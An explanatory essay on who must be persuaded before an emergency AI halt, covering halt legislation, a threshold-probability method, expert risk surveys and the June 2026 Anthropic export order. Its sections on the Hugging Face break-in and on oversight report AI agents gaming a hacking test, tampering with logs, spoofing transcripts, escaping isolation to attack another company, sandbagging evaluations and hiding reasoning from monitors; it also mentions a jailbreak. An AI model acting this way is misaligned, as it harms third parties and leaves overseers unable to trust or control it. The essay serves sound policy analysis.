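# Who must be persuaded before an emergency AI halt when experts disagree

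## What an emergency halt is and why it matters who decides

An emergency AI halt is an order to stop training, deploying or using an AI system immediately, before its developer has had a full hearing. Governments can issue similar orders for other technologies. In March 2019, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded two models of the Boeing 737 by emergency order. The law on halting AI is less developed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. No American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The government order that led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was an export-control measure.

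An emergency halt rests on a judgement that a system is dangerous, and AI scientists often disagree about that. Somebody's judgement still has to suffice, and the choice of that person or body can determine whether a halt happens at all. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 publicly reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of informational, economic and social harm mostly lacked anyone with clear legal authority to intervene, while cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems mostly lacked the technical means. These incidents are largely ordinary ones, such as deepfakes and fraud, so they are weak evidence about catastrophes, but they do show that the ability to stop a system and the right to stop it don't always go together.

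### What the order can stop

An emergency halt can stop a training run, a public deployment, or a developer's internal use of a model. In a training run, the developer uses large clusters of computers to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Stopping the run prevents a more capable model from being created. Stopping a public deployment takes an existing model away from its users, who are affected immediately. Internal use is the least visible of the three, because the developer's staff and automated agents work with a model that the public may never see.

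Serious incidents can begin during a company's internal use of AI, which a halt order limited to public deployment would not cover. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

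Two bills introduced in Congress that same month differ on this point. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, which the bill defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order could cover all of an activity or only part, such as access by certain people or use for certain purposes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down, but it does not list stopping training as an option.

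The AI Kill Switch Act also directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare milder steps: slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These steps could be safer than an abrupt shutdown, which in a chemical plant can release heat and pressure. Perez argues that an AI agent poses a similar problem because it leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent. A hospital or power grid that relied on the agent might suffer more from a sudden stop than from a gradual one.

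### Raising the alarm, advising, deciding and reviewing

The person who first sees a danger often lacks the authority to act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state wrote safety rules under which any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit orders it. A worker's right to walk away from a dangerous job is also different from the power to order a shutdown. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single national project to build AI of roughly human generality, points out that such a right would let one contractor refuse to work but would not halt the project.

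The roles of raising the alarm, advising, deciding and reviewing are easiest to see in the FRONTIER Act, which keeps them separate. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a licensed auditor that determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider a halt but may refuse one. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but the bill expressly states that the Under Secretary need not agree with the decision. An administrative hearing and then the federal courts provide review afterwards, and Congress receives a copy of each order.

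An adviser who can block an order is a second decision-maker, whatever the statute calls the post, so the wording on whether the adviser must agree matters a great deal. The timing of review matters too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary may issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask the Secretary for a hearing in that time, but no court may suspend the order before a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. The halt would therefore depend almost entirely on the Secretary's own reading of the evidence in the first weeks, when that evidence is likely to be thinnest.

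### Four kinds of decision-maker

A lawmaker can give the decision to a single official, a commission that votes, an independent technical panel or elected politicians.

A single official can decide quickly because only one person needs persuading. But one person's mistake, or one administration's grudge, is then enough to cause a halt or prevent one. The Next Web raised this objection to the AI Kill Switch Act in *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*, which said the "catch" was that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch.

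Several members of a commission must be persuaded, so no single member's error or interest decides the outcome. But a commission is slower, because its members must meet, hear the evidence and reach the required number of votes, and a dangerous system may keep running while they do.

The members of a technical panel can examine the test results for themselves, which a cabinet secretary usually cannot. But a halt takes something valuable away from people, and nobody has authorised computer scientists to decide how much the public should give up for a given reduction in risk.

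Elected politicians do have that authority, and voters can punish them for either kind of mistake. But they must take the science largely on trust, which is awkward when their scientific advisers disagree. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would give this power to the US President, who alone could order an immediate halt to the project's training runs. Because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks, the President could not use a remote switch and would have to act through a designated person inside. The President could act as quickly as any single official and would answer to voters, but the halt would still depend on one person's judgement.

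### Two errors and the probability that divides them

Each of these decision-makers can err through a false halt, which stops a system that was not dangerous, or a missed danger, which leaves a dangerous system running. Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely, even with simple machines. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. After a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator, the authority ordered prominent signs.

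A decision-maker must weigh the risk of a false halt against the risk of a missed danger. Doctors face the same kind of trade-off when they must treat a patient without a certain diagnosis, and they have a formal method for it, which *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. The method applies directly to a halt. Let C be the loss from a false halt and L the loss from a missed danger, each measured relative to the right choice in the same situation, so that the right choices have zero loss.

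| | The system is dangerous | The system is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | C |
| Carry on | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. Halting is a mistake only if the system is harmless, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C. Carrying on is a mistake only if the system is dangerous, so its average cost is p × L. Halting is therefore cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × C < p × L.

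Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + L), and dividing by C + L gives

p > C / (C + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Substituting L for B and C for H gives the right-hand side.

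The threshold can be very low or very high. In the examples given in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before they begin chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

If a missed danger would do 50 times as much harm as a false halt, the threshold for halting is a 1/51 probability of danger, or about 2%. Three scientists who have looked at the same model might put that probability at 1%, 3% and 30%.

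| Probability of danger | Average cost of halting | Average cost of carrying on | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 C | 0.50 C | Carry on |
| 3% | 0.97 C | 1.50 C | Halt |
| 30% | 0.70 C | 15.00 C | Halt |

The scientists at 3% and 30% disagree by a factor of ten, yet both should favour a halt because both estimates are above the threshold for halting. The scientists at 1% and 3% are much closer, but they should vote in opposite ways because the threshold lies between their estimates. The size of a scientific disagreement is therefore a poor guide to whether it should trouble the decision-maker, since it affects the decision only when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. A decision-maker who waits for the experts to agree on a number may be waiting unnecessarily.

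The threshold depends on the figure of 50, which no experiment on the model can establish. If a missed danger is only 10 times as bad as a false halt, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the scientist at 3% would no longer want a halt. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.1%, and all three scientists should want one. Evidence helps with parts of the ratio. Economists can estimate lost revenue, and Perez cites roughly 60,000 Gulf Coast jobs lost to the US moratorium on deepwater drilling that followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. But somebody must still judge how many jobs, or how many months of delay to a useful medicine, are as bad as a given chance of mass death. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a separate term to their formula for this judgment, which represents how heavily the person deciding weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Two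 people who agree on every probability can choose different values for that term without either making a scientific mistake.

Statutes tend not to set how probable a harm must be. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of serious harm on a stated scale, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, but it attaches no probability to "material". Whoever applies that word to a particular model will in effect choose a probability threshold, and that choice implies a view of how bad a false halt would be.

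### Where the formula stops helping

A halt would often avert only part of the loss, not all of it as the simple version assumes. Copies of the model may exist elsewhere, the system may work around the order, or a rival may be close behind with a similar system. If a halt averts a fraction e of the loss, the threshold becomes C/(C + eL). With L at 50 times C, the threshold is about 3.8% for a halt that averts half the loss and about 17% for one that averts a tenth. The scientist at 3% would now oppose the order in either case, even though her estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Experts who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about a halt because they differ on how well it would work.

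*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, gives a reason to act early. It argues that containing dangerous capabilities may be prohibitively difficult once the models exist, and that not training them would be far easier. An order to stop a training run may therefore prevent more harm than a later order to stop deployment. But it also has to rest on weaker evidence, because nobody can fully test an unfinished model.

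How bad each mistake would be may be unknown. If we know only that a missed danger would be between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as a false halt, the threshold for halting could be anywhere from 0.1% to 9%, and the arithmetic settles whether to halt only when the estimated probability of danger is outside that range. A false halt can also be dangerous. People defending computer networks were using one of the two models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026, so withdrawing it hurt security as well as sales.

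Finally, the formula fits a choice that has to be made now, on the evidence at hand. Djulbegovic and colleagues say the original model applies when no further diagnostic information is available. If better tests are a few weeks away, carrying on until they arrive may be better than an indefinite halt, provided that the danger is unlikely to strike in the meantime. A provisional halt would also allow time for testing. Suppose that a six-week halt does a tenth as much harm as a full one, and that testing in those six weeks would reveal the danger in time to prevent the same loss. The threshold for the short halt is then about 0.2%, so even the scientist at 1%, who would oppose a long halt, should support it.

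That agreement is worth having only if the six weeks produce better evidence, and with AI they may not. Perez collects experiments in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities, or disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them and then denied it. Clean results at the end of a provisional halt could mean that the system is safe, or only that it behaves well during tests.

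## What AI scientists disagree about when they judge danger

The threshold formula requires a probability of danger, but researchers' published estimates vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the institute's own expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe much lower, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

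Some of this gap is real disagreement. The rest arises because these people were answering different questions, with different dates, assumptions and outcomes.

### Who answered, and which question

The most detailed recent figures come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, which describes monthly surveys of 339 experts (including computer scientists and economists), members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between individuals, which a median doesn't show.

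In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked this under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers:

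| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two scientists could agree with every number in this table and still give very different overall estimates, because one expects rapid progress and the other doesn't.

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In its previous survey, in April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and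 found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. If LEAP's experts give too little weight to the rapid scenario, their overall estimate of catastrophe is too low even if both columns of the table are right.

Other surveys produce much higher numbers because they cover less severe outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants see the group's answers and then answer again. The University of Queensland (2026), some of whose researchers worked on the study, reported that these experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody acts to reduce the risk over the next five years. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses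 or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, whereas LEAP's question requires roughly 800 million deaths. The choice of participants also matters, because all but three of the 272 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people who choose that work were probably worried to begin with.

AI researchers as a whole seem calmer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 of them, in which only 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction, as their main worry. In the same survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9% saw more risks than benefits (Tech Brew, 2025). But the researchers answered in summer 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026)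 describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two results are compatible, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly.

Survey estimates of AI danger depend on who is asked, which is clearest when two groups answer almost the same question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the question to people attending an event at Harvard, and their median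 answer was about 50%. AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys, but much of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend an event on AI risk.

Changes in wording had less effect within the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares four versions of the question, three with a median answer of 5% and one with a median of 10%. Critics objected more to the subject of the questions than to their wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints that the framing promoted the idea of an AI apocalypse, and that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had declined to take part. If sceptics refuse to answer questions about extinction, the remaining respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole.

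Organisers can also misdescribe the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, it presented some results as the probabilities of slow and rapid progress, although it had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of progress. The comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised the text after readers objected.

None of these surveys supplies the p in the threshold formula. They cover AI in general over years or decades, but an official considering a halt needs the probability that one particular model is dangerous now. At most, the surveys suggest roughly how far apart two advisers' estimates may be before either has looked at the model.

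### Four kinds of disagreement

When scientists disagree about a particular model, the decision-maker needs to find out what they are disagreeing about, because more evidence can settle only some disputes.

Scientists may disagree about what happened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. The sources said that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Scientists outside the companies can't check this. The sources are anonymous, and employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. But evidence could largely resolve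 this dispute if the companies had to show their test records to someone independent.

Scientists who accept the same facts may disagree about what those facts imply for future harm. Some of the insiders in Mills's report think the problems are fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models entirely. Such differences come partly from habits of thought. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended a meeting of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI that October, describes how safety researchers used to consider outcomes as remote as an AI sending probes across the universe. Academics avoided that kind of speculation because they remembered the "AI winters", periods when their field had a bad name for promising more than it could deliver. The author thinks academics are still a bit more wary of speculation, but that AI can already do so much that worrying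 about it no longer requires much.

They may also disagree about what counts as danger. The LEAP experts who gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the same year. Fifty deaths is close to the FRONTIER Act's scale for a catastrophe. The same scientist could therefore tell the Secretary of Commerce that catastrophe is likely or very unlikely, depending on the definition used. At the other extreme, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a participant in the Delphi study who called the study's harm question "severely flawed". The participant wrote that if 200 graphic designers lost a year's work to AI, that alone would exceed a million dollars in damage, even if everybody else was better off. A legislature can write a definition to settle which of these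 harms should justify a halt, but no test of a model will settle that.

Finally, scientists may agree on how likely and how severe the harm is but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the Delphi study's researchers work, described the catastrophic risks in that study as far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk. An official who accepted those figures could still oppose a halt because of its downsides. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's view: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An expert on China's AI industry could help test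 that claim about a halt's downsides and how much good it would do, but not settle how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead.

Scientists don't usually label their disagreements this way, and a witness who tells a commission that a model is "not dangerous enough to stop" may be making all four judgements at once. The commission would have to ask about each one separately.

### Why sceptics and worried forecasters stayed apart

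Long discussion doesn't necessarily bring worried experts and sceptics closer together. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of the 22 participants, some were AI experts worried about the risk to humanity and the others were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. *Risk Analysis* later published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

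The two groups disagreed more about the long run than about the next few years, where their differences were too small to explain a gap of 20 percentage points. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of catastrophe need strong evidence, while the worried participants thought that building machines more capable than people was dangerous unless somebody showed otherwise. Misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

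The institute asked both groups which events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, or a similar body would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would make sceptics more worried, and the lack of one would reassure the more concerned group. But even the answer to this question was expected to narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

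The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. They disagreed much more about when such harm might come than about whether it would. This is still a large disagreement when deciding on an emergency halt, because someone who expects the danger centuries from now has little reason to stop a training run this week.

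The institute picked these 22 people because they disagreed, so the number on each side can't show how common either view is. They also met before the AI agents of 2026 existed. But the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that experts will converge during a 45-day provisional order, because these participants had about as long and didn't converge. It is more realistic for a decision-maker to ask each side in advance which test result would change its view of a particular model, and then use the 45 days to run that test.

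### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows all four kinds of disagreement. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in a post with the same title. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, which included attempts to tamper with logs. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by the technology company noze, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. They apparently attacked Hugging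 Face to learn how the scorer worked.

The basic facts of what happened are fairly secure, but some doubts remain. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so they could not simply trust the agents' own records. OpenAI also controlled the investigators' access and could redact their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. One reader of the report's copy on the forum LessWrong called for investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

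People who accept METR's account can still draw opposite conclusions from it. The agents were trying to get a better score, and nothing in the findings suggests that they were trying to harm anyone. That could be reassuring, because it points to a badly isolated test, which engineers can fix, or alarming, because such an ordinary goal was enough to make hundreds of agents attack another company. One agent worked out what the others were doing, called it malicious and refused to join in. An optimist could take this as a sign that safety training partly works, while a pessimist would point out that about 700 others went ahead.

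People who reacted publicly differed in how far ahead they looked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that AI development might have to be paced to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Altman was describing a security problem that better defences might contain. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further in an essay that Axios described, imagining agents that nobody could switch off. These agents would earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and Ball wrote that a "genuine loss of control" was entirely possible unless people acted.

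The break-in doesn't show which side is right. The agents escaped their environment and worked together without permission, which is close to what the adversarial collaboration's participants had said they would watch for. But agents that pay for their own computers, which would make a shutdown order useless, were still hypothetical when Ball wrote about them. A sceptic could reasonably say the question remains open, and a worried scientist could reply that this is a bad time to wait for the answer.

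Whether the break-in counts as a danger depends on how danger is defined. It killed nobody, so under the FRONTIER Act, which measures danger by deaths and injuries, it matters only as a sign of what a more capable system might do. Those who see it as a serious warning still disagree about how to respond. Axios reported that Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who had signed a petition on pacing AI development, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown. The Treasury answered that China would not pause, an objection that does not depend on what METR found.

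### Keeping dissent visible

A technical panel reporting on such a case could describe these differences or issue an agreed statement that hides them. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mostly describes them. Governments nominate an advisory panel for it, but the writers control the text. The January 2025 edition reported that expert opinion varied greatly on whether people might lose control of AI within the next several years. Some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

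Listing the three positions separately is more honest than giving a compromise figure, but a decision-maker would also need to know how many experts held each view and what probability they meant by "modest", which the passage omits. If the threshold for a halt is 2%, an expert who thinks the danger is likely and one who gives it a modest 5% should both support the order, and only those who find it implausible should oppose it. The report's three positions would then reduce to two. A decision-maker could see this if a panel attached numbers and reasons to each position, but would still have to work out how to weigh the numbers.

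### Whose judgement, and who pays for it

No single field can answer all the questions a halt raises. Machine-learning researchers can best judge whether a model concealed an ability during a test. They know less about whether a cyberattack it devised would get past a bank's defences. Security specialists, like those who wrote an open letter about the June 2026 order against Anthropic, are better able to judge that. If the fear is a biological weapon, a virologist may know more than either group. Hospital managers and grid engineers know what would fail if the model suddenly became unavailable, which affects how much harm a mistaken halt would do.

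Experts can also be given too much weight on questions outside their field. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect AI of roughly human generality within a few years. The LEAP panel's median date is 2050, but for a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Because the definitions differ, both groups could be right. Still, a career in national security prepares people better to judge how a hostile state would use such a system than when it will exist. Superforecasters have an excellent record on world events, but Todd found that they misjudged the recent pace of AI more than AI specialists did.

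Money and careers may also bias judgements of danger, in either direction. Employees of AI companies have salaries, and often shares, that a long halt would put at risk, so a decision-maker should be careful with their reassurances and give their warnings some extra credit. In 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic while saying, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), that the company doesn't yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Such statements are awkward for an employer. But the signatories asked only for tools that could slow development, which would put their pay and careers at much less risk than a halt would, and calling a product dangerously powerful can also advertise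 it.

Critics of the companies have interests too. A safety researcher's grants and reputation may depend on the danger being real, and an academic who has spent years dismissing it would be embarrassed to change position. According to noze, METR took no payment for its investigation, but evaluators like METR still need the companies to give them access next time. These interests are a reason to rely less on unsupported opinion and more on evidence that other people can check, though they don't show that any of these people is wrong.

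A panel that excluded everyone with a financial interest would lose most of the people who have seen the strongest models. The Delphi study, in which only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, shows what such a panel might look like. The panel could instead question company staff as witnesses, record their shareholdings, and leave the finding to members with no stake in the result.

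## The order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

The US government has once acted against specific frontier models at a day's notice, without a technical panel or a vote. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to shut down two models for every user within five hours. Security experts protested that the evidence showed no special danger, and the government lifted its controls 18 days later.

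### Four days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations look for flaws in their own software before attackers do. Fable 5 went to the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past such safeguards.

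The government knew the release was coming. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for showing officials new models before release and explicitly barred mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) pointed out. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says that officials expressly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company made the weaker claim that it had notified the government several times and nobody had objected. The Commerce Department had also tested Fable and found no significant concerns, according to a New York Times report that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

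Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak in Fable and told Anthropic. The finding then reached the government almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

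Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Axios did not name the companies or report what evidence they had. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* credited Amazon and the five others with finding a workaround that unlocked Mythos' full hacking abilities.

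Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the company got a call at about 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anonymous officials later said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not made himself available, but the company told Fortune (2026) that he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the White House's call. Both models were still up when the deadline passed.

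Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

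Lutnick had intended that result. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Amodei said on a call that evening that the letter meant the model couldn't stay available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

### An export rule used as an off switch

The Commerce Department published neither the letter nor its reasons, so lawyers had to infer the order's legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. The department usually creates a new licence requirement by publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. But it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and privately tells the company that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters to block sales of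 advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Export law could shut down a product in California because, under another rule, on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

It isn't clear that using a model over the internet is an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might have been controlling. The model's weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users. The law might also cover dangerous answers, because information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools can count as "technology". But a ban on all foreign access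 would then make sense only if Fable's safeguards couldn't block those answers. Finally, the government might claim to control access itself. Export law hasn't traditionally covered foreigners' use of software running on American servers, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to that use.

Rozenshtein still found the government's legal theory plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". One of his concerns was free speech, since courts have treated published computer code as protected expression. thezvi objected that the rule Lutnick seemed to rely on concerns items meant for use in listed countries such as China and Russia, while the letter applied worldwide. No court settled the matter, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. thezvi thought a lawsuit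 would probably have ended the negotiations, even if Anthropic had a good chance of winning.

### Who had been persuaded

Lutnick's agreement was legally enough, but a US official told Axios that Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Bessent had heard the warning first. These three men are the only people whose part in the decision is reasonably well documented. The letter came about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent and about four hours after the afternoon call to Anthropic.

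Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the order and that the law required none. S&P Global (2026) reported from the hearing that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences but do not have to approve "is informed" letters.

The role of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and government cybersecurity, is less clear. People familiar with the decision told the New York Times that NSA officials took no part in it on the Friday. But Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, over a different problem. The administration had approved 111 organisations to use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including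 a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

That older suspicion may have influenced the June order. A source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. thezvi, citing The Verge, thinks this was a confusion with the earlier episode. If the suspicion was a real reason, the officials with whom Anthropic argued about a jailbreak on Friday afternoon were also worried about Chinese access.

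Nobody has shown whether the officials consulted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, before Lutnick signed. When a committee member asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was CAISI's job. He insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global's report of the hearing does not record him saying that CAISI had examined Amazon's finding by 12 June. CAISI would have had about a day to do so. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed", which could mean before or after the order.

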